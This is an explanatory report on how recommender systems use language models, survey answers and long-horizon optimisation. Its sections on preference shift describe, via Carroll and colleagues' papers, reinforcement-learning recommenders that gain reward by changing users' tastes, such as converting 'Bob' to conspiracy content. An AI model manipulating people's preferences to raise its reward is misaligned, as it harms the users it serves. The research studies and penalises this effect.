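The field has since paid more attention to this, though researchers at a May 2024 seminar still had serious complaints. In the seminar's report, *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle), Neil Hurley says the choice of measures can seem arbitrary. Joeran Beel recalls a warning from more than a decade earlier that many papers lacked rigour, though he thinks this may have improved somewhat. Companies' A/B tests are better evidence because they record what people did when they saw the new recommendations,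 but companies choose which tests to publish, and outsiders can't repeat them.

### How language models read an item

Traditional recommenders give each video or post an arbitrary ID, and learn what the ID means from the people who respond to it. A language model can start with the content. LinkedIn's 2026 system for finding posts from outside a member's network shows how this works:

1. Software writes out each post as text, including its author's job title, its format and how popular it has been. It does the same for each member, listing their profile and the posts they have engaged with.
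2. A version of Meta's Llama 3 language model with three billion parameters reads each text and turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. As in older two-network systems, the posts nearest the member go on to the ranking model.

The model can therefore connect topics that share no keywords. Social Media Today repeats LinkedIn's example of a member interested in electrical engineering who engages with posts about small modular reactors. A keyword system might miss that link.

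The gains on stored data came from both the model's ability to read text and its training on members' behaviour. Choosing posts at random gave a recall at ten of 0.07. Llama 3 reached 0.24 with no training on LinkedIn data, and 0.42 after training on five million examples of how members had responded to posts.

The engineers also had to make the model take account of popularity, which the ranking model relies on. When they gave it raw counts, its scores had no relation to a post's popularity. After they added percentages and shortened the posts, the scores tracked popularity slightly and recall rose from 0.158 to 0.184. These changes led a system that could have judged posts mainly by their content to favour what other people already liked.

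YouTube's PLUM condenses a video's content into a list of numbers and finds the closest match among 2,048 standard patterns. It subtracts that pattern from the list, matches the remainder against a set of 1,024 patterns, and continues with smaller sets. The sequence of matches becomes the video's code, and similar videos have codes that begin the same way. A language model learns these codes as if they were new words. It then takes someone's watch history and writes the code of a video they might watch next.

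A new video can have a code before anyone has watched it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the method, reports that these codes have improved cold-start performance at Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. But viewing behaviour still matters. YouTube's engineers adjust the codes so that videos people watch together get similar ones. Without this step, PLUM's recall at ten fell from 14.4% to 12.6%.

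General knowledge of language seems to matter less than one might expect. In a separate test, He and colleagues trained four versions of the model and checked them against the next day's viewing:

| Starting point | Recall at ten without extra YouTube training | Recall at ten with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 19% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini language model | 23% | 28% |

The extra training covered watch histories and text about the videos, such as titles and captions. Once a model had this training, starting from Gemini added only one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from learning about YouTube.

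### What language models have gained in live tests

Several companies have now published results from live tests. The gains are real but mostly small.

| System | Published | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's PLUM, long videos | October 2025 | Views +0.80%, satisfaction +0.06% |
| YouTube's PLUM, Shorts | October 2025 | Views +0.39%, satisfaction +0.39% |
| LinkedIn's post retrieval | March 2026 | Members interacting daily +0.2%, revenue +0.8% |
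| Google's interest descriptions | June 2026 | Watch time +0.04%, active users +0.03% |
| Netflix's GenRec | August 2026 | Core measure +0.006% |

These systems were competing with recommenders that engineers had been improving for years, and most of them changed only one part of the process. At LinkedIn, for instance, posts from members' own networks make up more than 70% of what they see (Tang, 2026, *Connected Content Retriever*), so better suggestions from outside the network can affect only the rest.

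Gains were larger than average among people the platform knows little about. For LinkedIn members with few connections and few available posts, daily interactions rose by 1.17% and revenue by 3.29%. Most of Google's gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users. PLUM also suggested a wider range of videos, with 95% of its impressions spread over 2.6 times as many long videos and 13 times as many Shorts as the older system it was compared with. Although this comparison covers only PLUM's own suggestions and not the whole feed, the results suggest that reading content helps with both cold start and popularity bias.

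Some of the cold-start problem remains because of how companies use these models. Google wrote interest descriptions only for people with enough viewing history, which excludes new users. In November 2026, LinkedIn described another system, Profile Relevance, that matches posts with a summary of each member's profile. It considers factors such as topic, location, industry and seniority, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*. But according to Makhana Mornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026), a post is eligible only if an unconnected member has already liked, commented on or shared it, so someone else has to find it first.

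### Reranking for goals other than accuracy

A language model can also follow written instructions about what a good list should contain, such as a request to avoid conspiracy theories. An ordinary ranking model cannot directly follow such a request unless engineers build a separate prediction for it.

Ghasemian and colleagues tested this on 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 Americans who had watched political videos on YouTube. Each session was ten videos in a row and the 30 recommendations that followed. They gave summaries of these sessions to GPT-4o mini, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights are public. In one prompt, they asked for the order of recommendations that best suited the person's recent viewing. In the other, they also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints while staying relevant, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

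The main results cover right-leaning sessions because there were too few left-leaning ones for reliable estimates. Each score below is the chance that a video of the given kind ranks above one that isn't, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personalisation prompt | Prompt with added goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
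| On the session's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme, GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme, Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

With the personalisation prompt, all three models matched people's interests better than YouTube's order did. They also favoured videos that shared the person's politics, and two of them moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up. The added instructions reversed this on every model. They also removed most of the gain in relevance, but the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. The request for a wider range of viewpoints only undid the narrowing that personalisation had caused, leaving the top of the list no more politically varied than YouTube's.

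The models responded to politics without explicit instructions to do so. In a further test with artificial viewing histories, their recommendations mostly matched the topic when the subject was abortion or immigration, even if that meant promoting the opposing side. On elections, where the topics overlap more, the recommendations tended to match the viewer's political leaning.

This is strong evidence that a short written instruction can change what a recommender promotes, but weaker evidence about the effect on users, because nobody saw the reordered lists. People might have ignored the new recommendations or searched for the videos that the models had moved down.

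### What language models leave unsolved

Cost and delay still limit what platforms can do. Tang reports that LinkedIn has to score tens of thousands of posts from a member's network within about 120 milliseconds. Language models are too slow for this, so its engineers run them on posts and profiles in advance, and a member's latest activity can take up to 30 minutes to affect recommendations. Google's interest descriptions are ready only for a person's next visit. Google also used a smaller model than it wanted, although a larger one had produced more original topics. Netflix cut the text describing each viewer to about a third of its original length, with almost no loss of accuracy on stored data.

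These limits are likely to ease. When LinkedIn moved part of its ranking to faster chips, it could use a model 50 times larger, and time spent on content rose by 2.5%. PLUM takes just over half as much computation to train as the older system because it learns from far fewer examples.

Errors of judgement may be harder to fix. Li and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models recommend too many globally popular titles and invent titles that Netflix doesn't have. Netflix solved the second problem by restricting its model to scoring titles in the catalogue. Up to 5% of the codes that PLUM generates don't match any video. When Google's descriptions of users' interests were wrong, they often left out a main interest or included one based on a few stray viewings.

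Harmful content is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about it. Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label videos as conspiratorial or extreme. It flagged 88% of the videos that human reviewers had put in that category, but the reviewers had cleared 38% of the videos it flagged. The two reviewers had agreed only moderately with each other before a third person settled their differences. A platform that demoted everything the model flagged would penalise many legitimate videos. Safeguards also vary between models. When the researchers asked for rankings that favoured partisan videos, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A company that switched models could therefore change what people see even if it kept the same instructions.

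The most important gap is between describing an item and predicting how it will affect someone. A language model can accurately describe a video about marathon training, but the same video may lead one viewer to take up running and another, who is recovering from an eating disorder, to start exercising compulsively again. A model that also had the viewers' histories might predict the difference, but it would need examples of how such videos had affected people, and platforms rarely collect them. LinkedIn trained its model to predict whether members would linger on a post, react to it, comment on it or share it. YouTube trained PLUM on clicks, weighted by a measure of their value. Both models process far more information than their predecessors did, but they still learn what counts as success mainly from behaviour.

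Netflix has begun to estimate whether a title adds to total viewing or only replaces something else people would have watched. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes the method, which estimates how much people would have watched if the title had not been available. The company has checked the method against A/B tests. The same approach could in principle estimate whether a title left people better off, but Netflix would first need a way to measure that other than viewing time.

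## How recommendations change users and creators over time

Most of the predictions described so far, including Netflix's estimates of what people would otherwise have watched, treat each user's tastes as fixed. But tastes depend partly on what people have already seen or heard. Someone who hears a jazz recording every morning for a year may come to want jazz. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the recommender has shown them.

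### Short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders

Engineers can train a recommender to get the best response to the next item, or the best total response over weeks or months. Researchers call the first kind of recommender myopic. The second approach usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which sequences earn the most reward.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses clickbait to illustrate the weakness of myopic systems, which count only the next click. A misleading headline earns a click today but makes the user trust later recommendations less, and a myopic system ignores that loss. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

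Far-sighted systems have a different weakness, which is that they can score higher by changing what users like, even if nobody has told them to. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a believer, so every later exposure scores +100. Over two exposures the scores cancel out, but over three or more, converting Bob is the best strategy.

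Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case in which one irreversible step changes the user. If the changed user gives a higher average reward than the original user could, then with a long enough horizon the best policy is always to change the user. A longer horizon also makes slower influence possible. So engineers can't remove the problem by picking the right horizon, because a short one leaves out the later harm from clickbait and a long one makes it worthwhile to convert Bob.

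The second problem can arise even in the many feeds that rank by predicted responses to the next item, because companies often look for the weights on those predictions that maximise retention. If one set of weights gradually gives people tastes that bring them back more often, that set will do better in a long A/B test, even though no program planned the change.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

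One response is to have recommenders optimize only for the short term. A short conference paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argued instead for forecasting the preference shifts a system would cause and training the system to avoid the unwanted ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) set out the method in full.

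The model represents each user's preferences and each item as a list of numbers, as two-network recommenders do. The more closely the two lists align, the more the user values the item. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a neural network infers them from records of what people were offered and what they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and a rule converts that estimate into a probability for each possible choice. The rule assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. The network learns by predicting the recorded choices.

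Engineers can then test a new recommender before releasing it. The recommender offers a simulated user some items, the network predicts the user's choice and updates its estimate of their preferences, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can use many such runs to forecast how tastes would change across the population.

Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They pick two sets of preferences that they consider fairly safe and measure how far the user has moved from them. One is the set the user started with. The other, which they call natural, is the set the user would have developed if the recommender had shown random items. A shift counts as suspicious if people now choose things that would have been worth little to them under the safe preferences. The training goal then becomes:

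Score = value by current preferences + a × value by starting preferences + b × value by natural preferences

The first term is ordinary engagement, and the weights a and b set the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users tended to drift towards whatever tastes their feed would satisfy. They chose more predictably when their tastes were near either of two other points on the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their tastes there.

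| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they chose things that were worthless by their starting preferences. The myopic system pushed users the same way, though less strongly. So a recommender can change people without planning ahead, by continuing to serve what they respond to now, if that affects what they respond to next.

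The penalty worked, but it reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, a loss the paper calls slight. Simulated engagement can't be converted into watch time, but YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos looked like a failure after a far smaller loss. The penalised systems' higher totals are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained those systems to maximise that total.

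The figures in the table come from systems that had full access to the simulated users. In a more realistic test, the far-sighted systems trained on a model learned from 7,500 short histories. The penalised system still scored 15.5, against 3.4 for the unpenalised one. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's score as 7.2 but ranked the two systems correctly.

The simulations show that preference shifts can happen, but they don't establish how often, because the researchers designed them so that changing users benefits the recommender. The natural benchmark, a random feed, is also questionable because it would change people's tastes too. Judged against it, a recommender that introduced someone to a composer they came to love could look as suspicious as one that made them angrier.

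### What has happened with real users

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference influence occurs in practice. Some of the most relevant field evidence since then comes from a campaign that backfired. One of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. It ranked the clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night. Eight weeks later the difference was still 3.6%.

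Luo and colleagues think this apparent preference shift came more from changes in the recommender than from changes in the users. On their account, some people already liked celebrity content, and the clips gave the system evidence of it. The app then recommended more videos from categories that celebrity fans also watch, such as games and anime, and the increase tended to be larger in more closely related categories. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which suggests better matching in general. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this effect should have been concentrated in the related categories. Time spent on live streams, which the experiment didn't alter, stayed the same.

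The researchers concede that the clips may also have made people fonder of the app as a whole. Nobody asked these users what they wanted, and it is hard to tell from their behaviour alone whether the system discovered a taste or created it. A penalty like the one above could also mistake a long-standing interest for a new one if the system had missed it at the start. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone was glad of the extra viewing at 3 a.m.

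Researchers have surveyed people directly in political experiments, with mixed results. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two of these experiments. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment found that X's algorithmic feed shifted some opinions compared with a chronological one. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, in which simple changes to how software sampled and ranked posts affected the beliefs participants formed. However, these experiments measured opinions and beliefs rather than tastes in what to watch, and they didn't compare myopic recommenders with far-sighted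 ones.

Simulations that use language models in place of people test more directly whether recommendations change users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 language-model agents browse a service that recommended only action and horror films. The agents came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after 20 pages of recommendations. This result is a reason to run the experiment with people, because the agents may only be imitating how people are supposed to react.

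There still seems to be no published live test of whether a recommender trained on months of results moves people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, or of whether a penalty would prevent it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platforms' policies restrict live studies, which also tend to be short. Simulations can run for as long as researchers like, but their results depend on the assumptions built into them.

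### Jazz, conspiracy theories and the news

Suppose someone dislikes jazz, and a recommender keeps playing it until they love it. Their scores could be the same as Bob's, with a loss at first and a gain every time after that. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own example: a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. So a formula that uses only these scores would give the same result for the jazz and the conspiracy theory.

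The paper compares eight standards for judging a system that can change its user. Each one either encourages influence that people may not want or can rule out nearly everything. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Converting Bob is worthwhile, because he enjoys every later video |
| The user's at the end | Any change is acceptable if the user ends up approving of it |
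| The user's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system works to keep him one |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone to do better than that |
| Every version of the user that could arise | The system often can't do anything at all |

Deferring to a person's earlier preferences can even make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

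The last standard, unanimity, allows influence only if every possible self would find it at least as good as having no system. This seems right for a listener who has asked for help learning to like jazz, because both selves want the change. It also protects a listener who only wanted dance music. However, the paper's model cannot directly express the wish to acquire a taste, which is the difference between these two listeners.

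Bob's later approval of the conspiracy theory videos deserves less weight because it depends on his false belief that they are true. There is evidence that recommenders rarely cause such conversions. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), the Microsoft economist David Rothschild says it is "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and attributes most viewing of extreme content to demand. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical user is at risk. But we can't learn much from an average over all recommendations about the few people who do get drawn in, and a user's demand today may partly result from last year's recommendations.

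Losing interest in the news is the hardest of the three cases. Someone who read about politics every day may watch more and more cooking videos until the news disappears from their feed. Their later self doesn't miss it, but their earlier self might be appalled, or relieved if they had been reading out of anxiety. Other people also have a stake in whether citizens know what their government is doing, so even a change that both selves endorse could be bad for society.

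Platforms could misread this case in their own data. In the eight weeks after the sleep campaign, current affairs made up a 1.3% smaller share of treated users' recommendations than of other people's. But treated users watched 0.8% more current-affairs videos because they watched more of almost everything.

A workable test would consult users both before and after their interests change. A platform could ask people which interests they want to develop or keep, then show them some months later how their feed has changed and offer to reverse it. If someone asked for a change and still approves after seeing how it came about, they have endorsed it about as well as anyone can. Their approval means much less if they never asked for the change and approve only because of what the feed left out. Many changes would fall between these cases, and for those, making the change easy to reverse matters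 more than deciding whether the user's earlier or later preferences are right.

### What creators learn from the ranking

Recommendations change creators too. In a commentary published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in November 2026, Clementson argues that research on feeds has focused too much on viewers. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and what is available to everyone gradually changes.

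A hypothetical example shows why the usual experiments would not detect this. Suppose that 20% of new posts are angry and that ranking gives an angry post twice as much exposure as a calm one. Each month, creators adjust their mix of posts to match the mix people saw the month before.

| Month | Angry share of new posts | Angry share of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
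| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |

In month 5, researchers give a random group an unranked feed. Angry posts make up 80% of that feed and 89% of the ranked one, so the measured effect of ranking is nine percentage points, even though the share would have stayed at 20% without ranking. The experiment misses most of the effect because both feeds draw on a supply of posts that ranking has already changed. This supports Clementson's claim that weak short-term effects on viewers can coexist with serious damage to the information available to everyone. To measure the full effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the people who post in them.

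The example assumes that creators chase exposure without limit, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to Nieman Lab, political parties in Europe began running more negative advertisements because Facebook's algorithm favoured them. But Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, found no such response in American candidates' choice of topics. They analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment got far more engagement than tweets on the economy or health care. Yet candidates wrote mostly about the issues voters cared about most, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive topics were no more likely to raise them.

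This is partly because the extra engagement shrank as candidates posted more about divisive issues. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates feel bound to their voters' priorities. Professional creators who live on advertising revenue have no voters to answer to, so the result may not apply to them. The result also concerns only the topics candidates post about, not their tone, and a candidate can discuss health care angrily.

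Ranking may also affect what ordinary users post by distorting their sense of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side, and participants overestimated how normal such posts were. If people then post what they believe others post, even users who never check their likes could start posting more of this content.

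Platforms can also change the signals that creators receive. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that misinformation falls when likes are replaced by feedback telling posters whether others trust a post. A platform could try this without changing its ranking, but creators who earn money from views would still have a reason to watch their view counts.

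## Ranking by what people say they value

A trust button records a judgement that likes leave out, but only from people who choose to press it. A platform can instead ask a random sample of users what they thought of a particular item and use the answers to help rank everyone's feed. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) announced surveys about which posts people found inspirational, and YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among the signals behind its recommendations. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items.

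### From a few answers to a score for every video

Survey questions interrupt people, so platforms ask few, and people ignore most of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a question on about 0.5% of video views and that people click on fewer than 2% of these questions. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, but the recommender needs a score for every video it might show.

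Platforms usually choose at random which viewings to ask users about. A small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, but random questions also reach people who rarely like or comment on anything. Some groups still answer more readily than others. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of an app's audience but half of those who answer, and that 80% of heavy users like what they saw, compared with 40% of everyone else. The raw answers show 60% approval. If the platform weights each heavy user's answer by 0.4 and everyone else's by 1.6, it gets the correct figure of 48%.

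This correction works only for differences the platform can observe, such as age, region and activity. If satisfied light users answer and annoyed ones don't, the corrected figure will still be too high.

Next, a small model learns to predict the answers. Its inputs are mostly predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as the chance that a viewer will like, finish or skip a video. It might learn that people tend to think better of videos they are likely to share than of videos they are likely to finish but not share. The model has to be small because a few thousand answers aren't enough to train a large one. It can then estimate the answer for any viewer and video.

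Finally, the estimate enters the value formula. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe one way to do this, where p is the predicted chance of a good answer:

- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), so the worst predictions cost the most.
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

With invented scores, and with α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, the adjustment can reverse the order of three videos:

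| Video | Score before | p | Adjustment | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 1.12 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 1.02 |
| Football highlights | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Guitar lesson | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 1.10 |

The engineers chose the two cut-offs so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would agree with people's real answers. At that standard, roughly two in five demotions apply to a video the viewer would have rated well. They also left neutral answers out of the training data, because including them made the predictions worse.

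### Meta's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a system like this for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day Meta asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. The company's research suggests that a match depends on mood, sound and production style as well as topic. Its engineers converted the ratings to yes or no, trained a small model to predict them, and compared the model with the rules of thumb Meta had previously used to infer interests.

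Two of the measures they used need defining. Precision is the share of the videos labelled as matches that really are matches. Recall is the share of the real matches that the system finds. Meta's percentages imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests, so for 1,000 videos the results would look roughly like this:

| | Old heuristics | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches found | 179 | 260 |
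| Real matches missed | 215 | 134 |
| Videos wrongly labelled as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Videos correctly labelled as non-matches | 415 | 455 |

The old heuristics labelled 370 videos as matches and were right about 179 of them. There were 394 real matches in total. Meta reports that the new model raised precision, the share of labelled matches that were real, from 48.3% to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of real matches found, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy, the share of all videos labelled correctly, from 59.5% to 71.5%.

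The heuristics were slightly less accurate than labelling every video a non-match, which would have been right about 606 times in 1,000. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

Social Media Today misread these numbers when it reported that Meta's recommendation systems had achieved only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests, and that this had risen to more than 70%. The first figure is the precision of the old heuristics and the second appears to be the accuracy of the new model, so they aren't comparable. Neither figure measures the share of videos in people's feeds that matched their interests.

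Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. If these changes are relative, a starting share of 40 high ratings in every 100 would rise to about 42. Meta reports that people also saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. The company also uses the model's predictions when it retrieves candidate videos.

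The better ratings show that the predictions work in a live feed, but not that a match with someone's interests is good for them, because the model learned to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is harder to interpret because it is far larger than the gains of less than 1% that companies have reported from adding language models to mature recommenders, and Meta doesn't define "total user engagement" or say how long the test ran. Meta also says that retention improved, but gives no figure.

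### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and her colleagues, who also work at Meta, tested whether a different question would predict retention better. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put three questions to users of a large video feed in 18 countries. Each question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the viewer had skipped.

| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
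|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like this one | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | How far the video matched the viewer's interests | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 76,263 |

Answers to the first question had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The questions overlap, but the answers to one account for less than half of the variation in the answers to another.

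The researchers then built a model to predict whether someone would come back and watch videos the next day. It already had 28 days of the person's history, their activity that day and details of the video. Adding one survey answer changed its accuracy as follows:

| Information available to the model | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 76.0% |
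| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This isn't very surprising, since people answering it are forecasting the same behaviour that the model is meant to predict. Their answers are still useful to a platform, especially for users it has little data on.

The result for Worth Your Time is more troubling. Of the three questions, it comes closest to measuring endorsed value, but it did not help the model predict who would return. Perhaps people come back to feeds whether or not the videos were worth their time. Or the question may be too blunt, since Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" is a low bar and that answers to five-point questions tend to bunch at 4 and 5. Either way, a company that kept only the questions that predict retention would drop this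 one, which would be a loss. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to rank political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Bakhshi and colleagues used the question about returning to rank videos in a 14-day A/B test, with the boosts and demotions described above. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three visits in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed most, with reported content down by 1.36% and "not interested" taps down by 2.6%. (The paper's table has these figures as percentage changes in its heading and percentage points in its caption, but only a percentage change makes sense for sessions per user.) The table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which measures stayed the same.

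A five-point gain in predicting retention thus became a rise of a few hundredths of a percent in actual visits. One reason is that the prediction used people's real answers, while the live system relied on estimates of them. Another is that knowing who will return doesn't let a platform make more people return. The October 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* described the improvements as "substantial". The published abstract drops that word, and the authors now acknowledge that a 14-day test can't establish whether users benefit in the longer run.

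### Training the main model on the answers

Kuaishou's system uses survey answers to train the ranking model, without a separate score that engineers add afterwards. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and people can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The engineers wanted answers to reflect real viewing, but this rule excludes videos that people swipe away at once, which may be the worst recommendations.

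If engineers simply mixed the answers with records of clicks and watch time, the far more numerous records of behaviour would swamp them. Li and colleagues therefore train the model on three things at once:

Total error = error in predicting behaviour + λ₁ × error in predicting answers + λ₂ × alignment error

The first term trains the main part of the network, which learns from behaviour to put preferred videos above others. The second trains a separate survey part, which learns only from survey answers. The main part can use some of what the survey part has learned but can't overwrite it. The third term compares pairs of videos, one satisfying and one not, and trains the main part to widen the gap between their scores, using the survey part's scores as the reference point. It is adapted from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between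 two responses. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the survey answers count.

This design lets each new survey answer influence the ranking model as it trains, without engineers having to rebuild a separate predictor. It also makes the effect of the answers harder to inspect, because that effect is spread through the model's internal settings rather than contained in a boost whose size a company could publish.

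Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform. The results are easiest to judge beside Meta's:

| | Meta's interest model | Retentive Relevance | Kuaishou's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | Not given | 14 days | 7 days |
| Survey answers | High ratings +5.4%, low −6.84% | Not reported | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%, dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% |
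| Engagement | Total +5.2% | Likes +0.169% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Retention | Reported as higher, no figure | Sessions per user +0.030% | Seven-day measure +0.042% and +0.043% |

Where figures are reported, the effects on retention are positive but tiny. Engagement also rose in all three tests. That could mean people watch more when they like what they see, in which case the platform loses nothing by asking them. But companies are more likely to launch and publish changes that raise retention, so these results don't show how often users' survey answers favour a change that would reduce viewing. Nobody asked Kuaishou's users whether they wanted to spend the extra 0.3% to 0.4% of time in the app.

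Later work on the same system has gone back to measuring satisfaction by behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tries to correct biased satisfaction labels, and *DrEM* (2026) tries to make ranking less sensitive to noisy predictions. Both papers report gains from adding their methods to Kuaishou's questionnaire-trained system. *DrEM*'s gains were mostly smaller there than on a system trained on behaviour alone, which the paper takes as a sign that the questionnaire had already removed some of the noise. Both papers' "user satisfaction metrics" cover retention, viewing and actions such as likes and comments, but not answers to the questionnaire.

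### What the answers measure

Most viewers are never surveyed, so the ranking depends on how well a model predicts their answers. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with people's real answers. Such predictions are unreliable for any single video but can still improve a whole feed. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the videos in the top tenth of predictions would get an above-average answer, compared with 50% of videos chosen at random. Better models should raise the correlation, although inconsistency in people's own ratings limits how much.

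Small changes in wording also matter. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether a survey asked if a post made someone angry or if it would make people angry. YouTube's ratings bunched at the high end, so it offered mostly favourable options, running from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can misuse this freedom by trying different wordings until one supports a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing the question this way may have been a sensible way to find a useful signal, but it makes the answers weaker as independent evidence of what users want.

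The question about returning measures loyalty to the platform as much as benefit to the user, and better wording can't fix that. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, users keep returning to a feed that gives them only a quarter of the value it could, and they could truthfully say they were very likely to come back. The question can also undervalue help that works the first time, since someone who has just learned to fix a dripping tap may have no reason to return for more videos about taps.

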